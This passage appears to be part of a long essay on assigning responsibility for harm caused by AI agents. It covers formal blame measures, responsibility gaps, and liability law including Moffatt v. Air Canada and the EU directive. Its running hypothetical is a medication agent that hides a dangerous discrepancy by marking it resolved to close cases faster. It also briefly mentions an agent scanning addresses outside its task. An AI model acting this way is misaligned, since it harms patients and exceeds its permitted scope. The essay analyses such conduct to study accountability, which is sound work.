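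The result also depends on whether responsibility is calculated before or after the outcome. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays insecticide on a cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying has added 10 percentage points of risk. Once Glenn has a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is 10/30, so Joe's blame is 1/3. If the cold costs Glenn $300, this suggests damage of $100. An inquiry could apply the same calculation to a software update that raised the rate of medication errors, even if nobody can tell which errors the update caused.

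### The cost of acting differently

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of the alternative. We don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Their measure of *blameworthiness* compares what a person did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* - extra cost)/*N*

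Here δ is how much more likely the harm was than it would have been under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than what the person did. The larger *N* is, the less this cost counts as an excuse. The person's blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternatives.

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.10 if the clinician signs a draft unread and 0.02 if the clinician compares it with the original records, which takes six minutes. Then δ = 0.08. If *N* is ten minutes, the clinician's blameworthiness is 0.08 × 4/10 = 0.032. If *N* is an hour, it is 0.08 × 54/60 = 0.072, more than twice as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect *N* to depend on the situation, and the formula does not determine its value.

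The measure fails for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and does so too. Since no single fisherman could have changed much, each has blameworthiness close to zero, although together they wiped out the fish.

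Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blameworthiness of the whole group, which depends on how costly it would have been to coordinate. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines are therefore more blameworthy as a group than fishermen who share no language. They then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value, the only method that meets three conditions: the individual amounts add up to the group's total, swapping people's names changes nothing, and a person who adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another gets at least as much blame in the first. In one of their examples, a committee fails to pass a bill that all its members want. A member who could have changed her vote at a cost of 500 gets blame of 0.120, compared with 0.073 for one whose cost was 2,000.

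The ward's clinicians may be in the same position as the fishermen. If one refuses to sign unread drafts, the managers can pass the drafts to a colleague, so each clinician can reasonably think that refusing is pointless. Together, they could have forced the hospital to provide more time. How much blame they share depends on how hard it would have been to organise acting together.

Not everyone accepts that a group's blame can be divided into individual amounts. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compares collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients rather than any one of them. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines the related problem of decisions for which no single member of a group is responsible. It proves that when everyone has perfect information, a procedure avoids such decisions if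 and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which leaves the decision to one member. A hospital that wants one person to be responsible for every discharge would therefore have to give that person real power to decide, rather than only require their signature.

### Strategies, chance and partial knowledge

The models so far treat each party as making one choice, but actors on a ward act repeatedly, react to one another and see only part of what is happening. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines responsibility for such settings in terms of actors' strategies and knowledge.

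Knowledge matters because a person can have a way to prevent harm without being able to recognise it. Suppose one of the clinician's 20 draft summaries hides a dangerous discrepancy. Opening that patient's original records would prevent the harm, but if all 20 summaries look alike, the clinician can't tell which patient's records to open. With time to check only five patients, the clinician's best available strategy is to pick any five, which has a 5/20, or 1/4, chance of including the right one.

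Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add chance. Two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they collide. If vehicle 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2; for vehicle 2 the figure is 0.6. Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash is when some vehicles stick to what they did and the others do their best to avoid it:

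| Who fails to brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both vehicles | 1 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value then averages how much each vehicle adds. For vehicle 1 this is

½ × (0.6 - 0.12) + ½ × (1 - 0.2) = 0.64

and for vehicle 2 it is 0.24. The two add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, because that much risk would have existed even if both had braked. Vehicle 1 gets the larger share because it was better able to stop.

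This makes sense for a single journey, but it means that the owner of vehicle 2 could reduce the vehicle's share of responsibility by neglecting its tyres. If the tyres were so bad that vehicle 2 would have failed to stop with probability 0.9, its share would fall from 0.24 to 0.06, and vehicle 1's would rise to 0.76. To avoid this, the modeller has to include the earlier decision about the tyres as somebody's choice. Likewise, a clinician with no time to check deserves a small share, but the calculation omits the rest unless the model includes the managers' decision about staffing.

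Mu and Najib show how to find stable combinations of strategies when each actor weighs its reward against the responsibility it would bear, though they do not claim to formalise moral responsibility. A designer could use this method to test, before anyone gets hurt, whether a penalty would change a machine's behaviour.

### What was the machine trying to do?

Investigators may also want to know whether an outcome was the actor's aim or a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention using only the actor's preferences, beliefs and options. Roughly, an actor intends an outcome of an act if it would not have preferred the act had the outcome been the same with or without it.

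The medication agent's weights from the earlier goal model, 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for speed, are enough to apply the definition. Marking the discrepancy as resolved scored +50, and escalating it scored -25. Now hold one outcome fixed at the value it has when the agent marks the discrepancy as resolved:

- *Speed fixed at +75.* Escalating scores 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 75 = 75, which is more than 50. The agent would have escalated, so it was trying to affect speed.
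- *Safety fixed at -50.* Escalating scores 0.2 × (-50) + 0.8 × (-50) = -50, which is less than 50. The agent would still have marked the discrepancy as resolved, so it was not trying to affect safety.

In this technical sense the agent intended a quick closure, and the danger to the patient was a side effect. (Whether a machine can deserve blame for its intentions is a different question.)

The calculation requires the machine's weights, which an inquiry seldom has. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) infers intention from the machine's policy, the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. The thesis's two measures are *agency*, which is roughly how far the outcome depended on the machine's choices, and the *intention quotient*, which is how close the machine's policy was to the one that would have made the outcome most likely.

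Suppose the medication agent could have kept the probability of harm as low as 5% or pushed it as high as 80%, and its actual policy produced 65%. The agent therefore raised the risk by 60 of the 75 percentage points it could control, or 80% of the way to the most harmful policy. This could be explained by an intention to harm patients, or by a concern only for speed if the fastest action was also the most dangerous one. To tell the two apart, the inquiry needs cases in which escalating is faster. The thesis therefore adds counterfactual scenarios to the evidence from the actual run. A hospital could do the same on a test copy of the software.

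### Finding the fault in practice

All these calculations require knowing what each party did and what would have happened otherwise. With AI agents, this may mean searching a long log for the step that went wrong. In 2025 a benchmark called Who and When tested language models on this task, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the AI agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but the benchmark's definition of a fault is still useful. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Under this but-for test, a run with two fatal errors may have no decisive error, because correcting either one alone would not prevent the failure.

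Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose collecting the evidence while the system runs. By *provenance* they mean a record that connects an outcome to the components that produced it and to the parties behind those components. They define a party's causal contribution as

probability of harm in the actual run - probability of harm without that party's decisions

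A party gets responsibility in proportion to its contribution to the harm, but only if it should have foreseen that harm. Hu and colleagues judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed actor in that role would have expected, so that nobody gains by skipping safety checks. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed this gap, for example through standards or certification, so the total is always 1.

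They trained monitors to recognise failing runs from the first steps, and tested them on four benchmarks. All the monitors did much better than chance. Their example comes from WebArena, in which AI agents carry out tasks on websites. The monitor sorts the behaviour so far into states and estimates the risk of failure in each. A search suited to the task had a risk of 0.038. The risk was 0.510 for a misdirected search query, which typically occurred a quarter of the way through the run, and 0.434 for leaving for an outside search engine, typically at 40%.

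Hu and colleagues then assign responsibility for such a failure, but only part of the assignment comes from these data:

| Part of the allocation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The risk of each state and when it occurs | Data from the runs |
| The misdirected search points to the skill's developer, who set no limits on retrieval | Hu and colleagues' interpretation |
| The outside search points to the platform operator, who did not restrict navigation | Hu and colleagues' interpretation |
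| The AI agent's developer is responsible for not testing the components together | Hu and colleagues' interpretation |
| The user has almost no responsibility without prior authorisation or a warning about the risk | A judgment about what users can foresee |
| Institutions get the remainder | The definition |
| How much legal, ethical and technical considerations count | Weights that people must set before deployment |

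The example therefore gives no number for any party's responsibility. Hu and colleagues also name no one as responsible for the riskiest state, an early return to the homepage with a risk of 0.857.

A high risk of failure in some state does not show that the state caused the failure. For example, misdirected searches may be common in runs that fail because the task is hard. The monitors estimate the probability of failure given what has happened so far, which corresponds to the first term of the formula. The second term requires rerunning the task without the party's decisions. Hu and colleagues call a party's contribution a "theoretical anchor" that nobody observes directly.

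Even with perfect data, the formula would assign no responsibility to the clinician or the pharmacist, although each one's omission was enough to injure the patient. Removing either omission alone leaves the probability of harm unchanged, so both contributions are zero and all the responsibility would go to institutions. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility solves this problem by considering changes to more than one party at a time, and a provenance record could supply the facts for that calculation instead of the formula.

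### What people have to decide first

Halpern observes that disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about the causal model, and that the mathematics can describe such a dispute but not settle it. In these models, only a variable that the modeller allows to vary can be a cause. Most people would treat the oxygen in a forest as a background condition of a fire, so it would not count as a cause. The hospital's managers might prefer to treat staffing the same way. If the model fixes the clinician's time at 30 minutes for 20 patients, the managers' decision cannot be a cause, however careful the calculation is.

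The result also depends on how the parties are listed. When the harm required omissions by all three of the medication agent, the clinician and the pharmacist, each had a Shapley share of 1/3. If the supplier answers for the medication agent, its share is 1/3 when the inquiry treats the clinician and the pharmacist as separate parties. Its share rises to 1/2 when the inquiry treats them as one party, the hospital that employs them, although nobody acted differently.

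A third input is the norm that somebody breached, which matters most for omissions. A visiting physiotherapist or the patient's daughter, who is a nurse, could have looked at the patient's medicines and noticed the error. Counterfactually, their omissions were just as necessary for the harm as the clinician's. If the model includes them, five parties each have a share of 1/5. Unlike the daughter, the clinician had a duty to check, which no counterfactual can establish. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that courts may consider how far each person departed from a legal norm, and leave this to future work.

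A responsibility model drawn up before an accident would settle who had which duty. After the accident, the inquiry should publish its causal model along with each party's share of responsibility, and repeat the calculation with the parties and background conditions that the other side proposes. If the supplier's share is between 1/3 and 1/2 under every list of parties and conditions that either side can defend, the inquiry can report that range.

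## Does modelling a machine with goals make it responsible?

In one version of the ward's accident, the medication agent had two thirds of the causal responsibility for the harm, as measured by the Shapley value. The supplier might welcome that result. The goal model describes the software as wanting quick closures and choosing a harmful option over a safer one, and we often blame people who act like that. Whether we can also blame the software depends on what we mean when we model a machine as wanting something.

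### Why describe a machine by its goals?

One of the practice's two sources is Allen Newell's 1982 paper "The Knowledge Level". An engineer can describe a computer as circuits or as a program. At Newell's *knowledge level*, the engineer states only what the machine knows and what its goals are, and assumes that it will take actions it knows will serve those goals. Yu points out that engineers can use such a description to specify an AI agent and to reason about its behaviour without knowing how the software works.

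The other source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. If you assume that a chess program wants to win, you can often guess its next move without reading any code. *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popa, 2021) explains that Dennett counts anything whose behaviour people can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Even something as simple as a thermostat counts, because you can predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees.

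The i* actor follows both ideas, since an analyst describes it from the outside and ignores its mechanism. Yu also gives a reason for attributing intentions to machines in particular: they "embody design intents and rationales". A booking program has the goal of filling appointments because somebody designed it to fill them.

For conventional software, the designers' intentions usually match the best prediction of what the software will do. The two can differ when a machine learns. For example, nobody intended the medication agent to give safety a weight of 0.2 and speed a weight of 0.8, but those weights predict what it does.

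Neither the designers' intentions nor the machine's predictability justifies shifting blame from the supplier to the machine. The intentions are the designers' own, so any responsibility based on them belongs to the designers. As for predictability, we can predict what a thermostat will do, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for a cold room.

### What if nobody can know an actor's goals?

*What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, 2017) questions the use of goals even for people. Jureta assumes that "I cannot know your intentional states", meaning that nobody has a repeatable way to check what another person wants or believes. If you order coffee with a friend, you may want the coffee or only the conversation. I can ask you and watch you, but I can't check my conclusion against your mind. Goal models contain many such conclusions. Jureta considers i* the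 language that ties requirements most strongly to what actors want.

Jureta finds six problems with requirements that are supposed to record what stakeholders want:

| Problem | Why the recorded goal may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Non-verifiable | Nobody can check it against the stakeholder's mind |
| Uncertain | It concerns what people will want once the system exists |
| Speculative | The system may offer experiences nobody has had; in 1995 nobody could say how many buttons they wanted on a smartphone |
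| Expiring | People change their minds between the interview and the delivery |
| Distorted | People may have reasons not to say what they want |
| Incomplete | People leave out what seems obvious to them |

Jureta argues that an analyst can't avoid the problem by recording only what stakeholders say and making no claim about their minds, because someone will eventually ask why a statement is in the model, and the answer will be that somebody wants it.

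Jureta therefore proposes writing a requirement as a hypothesis that other people can test, and recording where it came from, how to test it, how old it is and what the project risks if it is wrong. In one example, from a company that matched freight with lorries, the team assumed that customers would enter their own data about freight, equipment and drivers. The team could test this by watching a few prospective customers use a prototype. Some stakeholders later asked for the company's own staff to be able to enter the data, which was a sign that the assumption might no longer hold.

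The premise about other minds is stricter than an analyst needs. Nobody can be certain that a patient wants to go home, but ward staff can have enough evidence to act on it. The practical advice doesn't depend on that premise. An analyst who could read minds would still face the uncertain, speculative and expiring goals in the table, because those concern what people will want later. Jureta supports the advice with personal experience of about a dozen products, some of which suffered because the team relied too much on what people said they wanted.

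Jureta's proposal works better for machines than for people. "The medication agent gives safety a weight of 0.2" becomes a hypothesis about which discrepancies the agent will escalate. The hospital can test this hypothesis on old cases and then repeat them all with one detail changed, which a pharmacist would not agree to do. So for a machine, "goal" can be shorthand for a tested prediction. A machine doesn't need a mind to have a goal in this sense, and finding such a goal is not evidence that the machine is guilty.

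For people, the word "goal" also has a use that testing can't replace. Jureta's freight company also predicted that its system would lower prices by removing the brokers' bias. A test can show whether prices fell, but not why the customers' savings should matter more than the brokers' income. To settle that, somebody has to ask the people concerned what they want, even if the answers are unreliable.

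### One kind of actor, or two?

Researchers who work with i* disagree about whether machines and people should share a concept at all. Breaux, Guizzardi and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI*, report a panel discussion on this at that year's iStar workshop. (GORE stands for goal-oriented requirements engineering.)

The argument for using one concept for both people and machines is that it avoids "prejudging the human-machine boundary". A software company that wants to improve its customer support could have customers talk to an AI agent or to an employee who consults one, or it could build the help into the product. An analyst who draws a single support actor can compare all three. Drawing separate boxes for the employee and the tool would mean deciding who talks to customers before comparing the options.

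The case against a shared concept is that it encourages people to see agency where there is none. The panel compared this to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds or electrical sockets. AI systems may appear to reason and intend more than they do, so it may be safer to regard them as tools. The panel was also sceptical about granting AI systems autonomy and did not agree on how to model them.

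Drawing the medication agent as a tool would have a serious drawback. In i*, a tool would be a resource, which has no alternatives or preferences, so the diagram couldn't show that the software and the hospital weigh safety differently. Researchers could test whether the actor symbol misleads readers about blame by showing two groups the same accident, with the software as an actor for one group and as a resource for the other, and asking who was at fault. The panel report mentions no such experiment.

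### Delegated agency, or agency in degrees?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives the tool view a philosophical basis. A person who makes a claim commits to it, and others can challenge it, ask for reasons and impose consequences if the reasons are bad. According to Fenoglio, a language model produces text without being in that position. Only people judge whether the text is correct, answer for it and act on it.

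Fenoglio therefore calls agentic AI "delegated human agency". People set the objectives, permissions and stopping conditions, and the software chooses and carries out steps within them. It may take steps that nobody foresaw, too fast for anyone to intervene. Fenoglio accepts that people can lose control this way, but calls it "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", and argues that the people who set up the system remain accountable.

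Fenoglio argues that becoming more capable wouldn't make a machine accountable, because accountability depends on holding a position in a social practice. Similarly, someone who knows more about medicines than any pharmacist still can't sign as one without a licence. The argument therefore depends on how society now treats machines, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

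The claim that people set the objectives is less secure. Nobody told the medication agent to give speed four times as much weight as safety. Fenoglio would probably treat this as a badly specified objective, for which people are still accountable. They do seem accountable, but that doesn't show that the software lacks goals in Dennett's sense. Fenoglio objects that people turn the intentional stance, a useful way of predicting a system, into a claim about what the system is.

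Those who do ascribe goals to current systems have a good reply, which is that agency comes in degrees. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium in May 2026 at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels:

- *Minimal agency:* pursuing goals, interacting with an environment and adapting to it.
- *Intentional agency:* also having beliefs, desires and intentions.
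- *Rational agency:* also being able to examine those beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons.

Sebo warned against holding machines to stricter standards than people, whose goals also come partly from biology and upbringing. This is a strong answer to the objection that machines aren't agents because their goals come from outside. By that reasoning, a nurse who took up nursing because of her mother wouldn't be an agent either. At the same event, Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, argued that much of governance doesn't require deciding whether a system is conscious. Regulators can look at whether it pursues goals, plans far ahead, behaves flexibly and affects the world directly.

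Other speakers disagreed. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs or desires and only reproduce patterns in text, so the more immediate danger is that people treat them as agents. Xabier Barandiaran argued that outcomes must matter to an agent itself, as they do to a living thing that has to keep itself alive. By that standard, the medication agent is not an agent, because a quick closure leaves it no better off than a slow one.

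For requirements work, the graded view is more useful than either extreme. An analyst can say that the medication agent has minimal agency and leave the rest open. But the graded view doesn't help the supplier, because Sebo connects responsibility with the higher levels of agency, and the medication agent can't consider whether speed deserves so much weight. AI agents built on language models are a harder case because they can discuss their own behaviour, though describing a preference isn't the same as giving it up for a good reason. Fenoglio cites research in which models could, when asked, describe tendencies they had acquired in training, although their introspection was unreliable.

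### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that if software can't bear the blame, sometimes its makers and users can't either. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, the fault is yours, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's, because no candle user expects an explosion.

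Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Once a machine learns from its surroundings, its makers and operators can no longer predict or control its behaviour well enough.
3. Nobody else has that knowledge and control.
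4. So there are harms for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. In each case, the programmer wrote a reasonable learning method, and the harmful behaviour came from what the machine learned later. Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the work.

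People can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A driver who speeds past a school can't say which child is in danger. Suppose the supplier's tests show that the medication agent misses 5% of dangerous discrepancies, and the hospital has 200 of these a year. The supplier can expect about ten misses a year, though it can't predict which patients they will affect. Matthias considers and rejects this kind of statistical knowledge, because a figure for how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But people can deserve blame for taking an unreasonable risk even if they had no such guarantee.

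Matthias partly concedes this. A manufacturer who sells learning lifts without proper warnings may be responsible for selling them, though not for the particular half-hour wait. So the foresight premise leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than it first seems to. If it is reckless to use software that misses ten patients a year, the people who chose to use it are to blame. But if ten misses is the best anyone can do and everybody took proper care, there may be no one to blame for them, as hospitals already find with the rare side effects of good medicines.

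The premise about control is strongest for machines that keep learning while they work. A lift, for example, will serve a building badly if it can't adapt when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, as may happen. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and tests before delivery can't find them all. The premise is weaker for the medication agent, because the supplier finished training it before it reached the ward and could have tested it on small discrepancies that were dangerous.

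Designers also keep some control over a machine that never stops learning. The lift's designers could have made it answer every call within five minutes, whatever it had learned about traffic. The executive's wait would then be evidence that they had left out a limit that was their job to set. Matthias could answer that nobody can foresee every limit a machine will need, and the case of the log-analysis agent that began scanning outside addresses supports that answer. Learning therefore reduces designers' control without removing it, and how much they keep depends largely on what they do.

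The remaining premise, that only humans can be responsible, overlooks organisations. In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with companies, which are also non-human agents with goals. We hold companies responsible for some things that we don't blame on any single employee, and List argues that an AI system could in principle be responsible too. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

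The comparison has a limit. A company can reconsider its goals because it contains people who can argue about them in a meeting. The medication agent contains nobody like that, so it would fall under List's second option, and the responsibility would lie with the supplier or the hospital. (How the law arranges this is a separate matter.)

### Closing the gap, denying it or welcoming it

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one of several gaps. They distinguish four. In the table, the examples and remedies for the ward are invented:

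| Gap | What is missing | On the ward | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person we can fairly blame | Everyone took care, but the agent still missed a dangerous discrepancy | Give the managers who approve the software its test results and a duty to act on them |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | The clinician can't tell the patient why the summary omitted the discrepancy | Show the clinician the original records |
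| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A public hospital can't explain the error because the supplier keeps its model secret | Require access to the model and training records in the contract |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able to fulfil it | The supplier's engineers think only about closing times | Let the engineers work with pharmacists, and give them time to test for harm |

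The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains itself may help the clinician talk to the patient. But the explanation may come only after the harm and be understood by only a few specialists, in which case it wouldn't have helped anyone prevent the error. Compensation pays the patient without making the engineers more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that a gap in culpability can arise without a system that learns. Large bureaucracies produce one whenever many people each contribute a little to a bad result.

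They reject the fatalism they find in Matthias. A military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can deserve blame for the civilians it kills, because the commander understood the danger when deciding to use it. They propose designing whole systems, including the people in them, for "meaningful human control", so that the systems respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities, but this proposal is only outlined in the paper.

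Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are equally critical of those who think the gap is harmless. They discuss a 2016 paper by Simpson and Müller, which compares AI with bridges that occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts such accidents, provided the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could leave engineers to decide what counts as reasonable. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests.

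Other philosophers doubt that the machine acts independently enough to create a gap. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argues that they exercise it in collaboration with people, who initiate, supervise and manage it. The question is then which of these people is most responsible. On the ward, this view points to the managers who introduced the software and could switch it off. It applies less well to the clinician, whose supervision was mainly nominal.

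Popa goes further, arguing that a machine's agency consists partly of human goals. A machine can choose subgoals and have minimal agency, but the larger goals it serves belong to the people who designed and approved it. To judge an accident, Popa asks which human goals the machine should have served and which other norms it should not have undermined. The robot pet was meant to entertain a child, and its designers should have made sure it did so safely. The medication agent served the managers' wish for shorter delays but undermined the norm that patients go home on the right medicines.

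Popa's questions are useful for an inquiry, but they don't fully answer Matthias. Popa discusses another of Matthias's examples, a learning Mars rover that falls into a hole, and says that designers may not anticipate the first fall but should consider it in future designs. That gives them a duty to improve the next rover but doesn't make them blameworthy for losing this one. Popa agrees with Matthias that we shouldn't blame people for what they couldn't fully control, and so replaces part of the blame with responsibility for the future, shared among designers and the institutions that approve the technology.

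Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can include new kinds of machine. After an accident, for instance, people can still demand explanations, correct the software and change who may use it. The patient might feel that this avoids the question of who deserves blame. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment. Some accidents may have no fair target for resentment, but almost all involve someone who is responsible if responsibility also covers explaining and putting things right.

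Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, even though no better option was available. Handing the decision to a machine could spare people that guilt. The argument has some force in the intensive care case, though people would still have to choose the rule by which the machine decides. It doesn't apply to the medication agent, whose choice wasn't tragic because escalating the discrepancy would have taken a pharmacist a few minutes.

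### What an i* actor lacks

We can now compare the definition of an i* actor with what moral responsibility seems to require. The conditions below combine Matthias's account of responsibility with Sebo's idea of rational agency:

| Condition | Does every i* actor meet it? | The medication agent |
|---|---|---|
| It has alternatives | Yes, because an actor is free to choose how to reach its goals | It could escalate the discrepancy or mark it as resolved |
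| It acts on goals and beliefs | Yes, in the sense that the analyst describes it that way | Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 predict its choices |
| It knows the relevant facts | No, because an actor's beliefs can be false | It received no information about patients after discharge |
| It can see that an action is wrong and change its goals for that reason | No | Its weights change only if somebody retrains it |
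| It can explain itself and answer for the outcome | No | Its log is evidence, but it can't answer for what it did |

The supplier's argument used only the conditions in the first two rows. A thermostat with two settings could satisfy those in a model, so they can't be enough for blame. The pharmacist has the same symbol in the same diagram but can deserve blame, because the remaining conditions may also hold for a person with training, a professional duty and access to the records. The analyst has to establish each of those conditions separately.

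Analysts can therefore keep one actor concept for people and machines, as long as they don't use it to decide who is responsible for a failure. The diagram could name the person or organisation responsible for each machine actor beside it, in line with Chopra and Singh's rule that only people and organisations can owe commitments. If nobody at the hospital or the supplier agrees to be named for the medication agent, the hospital has found a responsibility gap before the software is used on patients.

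## Who answers in law and in recent incidents?

Judges ask what each person or company owed the injured party, whether it fell short, and whether that caused the loss. A diagram that names someone as responsible for the medication agent doesn't bind them. Nobody can sue the software itself in any of the legal systems below, so its choices matter only as evidence about the people who built, sold or deployed it.

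### An airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for bereavement fares on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but got no refund.

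According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents (in the legal sense), servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The airline didn't explicitly say that the chatbot was responsible for itself, but the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took its argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and the airline responsible for everything on it.

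The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of these elements depends on how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Rivers held that a chatbot and a static page should be treated alike.

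The deciding evidence was a screenshot Moffatt had kept. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract but never produced them, so that defence failed. Because it also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, which made the damages $650.88.

A written requirement that the chatbot's answers match the fare rules, together with test results, would have been evidence that Air Canada took reasonable care. If the airline had the requirement but never ran any tests, the requirement could have helped Moffatt instead, by showing that Air Canada knew what could go wrong and didn't check. An internal record that the chatbot had no authority over refunds would probably have made no difference, because Moffatt couldn't have seen it.

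The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. A better-prepared defendant might have explained its argument.

### California removes one defence

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives", and the medication agent's learned preference for speed could well count as an implicit objective.

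*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, the author of AB 316, calling the bill "a simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but its power depends on what it leaves in place. It does not itself make anyone liable, so the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants may also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

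The supplier can still use Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap to dispute foreseeability. It can plead that nobody could have foreseen what the medication agent would learn, though not that the agent acted on its own. The supplier's test log would then be the main evidence. It would help the supplier if the agent had been tested on small but dangerous discrepancies and escalated them all, and the patient if it showed misses. A supplier that ran no such tests would have to persuade the court that a careful company wouldn't have run them either.

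The clinician risks being blamed for other people's faults, since the supplier and the hospital can both point to the clinician's signature. A delegation record would be the clinician's best protection if it stated how much time and which documents the hospital provided for each check. It would also show that managers allowed 30 minutes for 20 drafts, so they would have less reason to want it in evidence.

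### A product that learns

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person needs to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

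A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can behave unexpectedly should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The maker of a robot pet that learned to gallop into children would therefore have to pay for the harm, whether or not anyone was at fault.

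Suppose the supplier first sells the medication agent in January 2027. The agent acquired its habit in training, so the defect was there from the start. The supplier could escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may exclude this defence. That defence would be unlikely to work here, because a test on small, dangerous discrepancies would have revealed the habit. The clinician's failure to notice the error doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the patient. The shares of responsibility matter only if the supplier later tries to recover part of the money from the hospital.

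Patients rarely have the documents they need to prove a defect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut this. The following records would matter most on the ward:

| Record | What it could prove | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to escalate every dangerous discrepancy | How much safety the supplier promised | The patient |
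| Test results for each type of ward | What the supplier knew before the sale | The supplier if the results were good, otherwise the patient |
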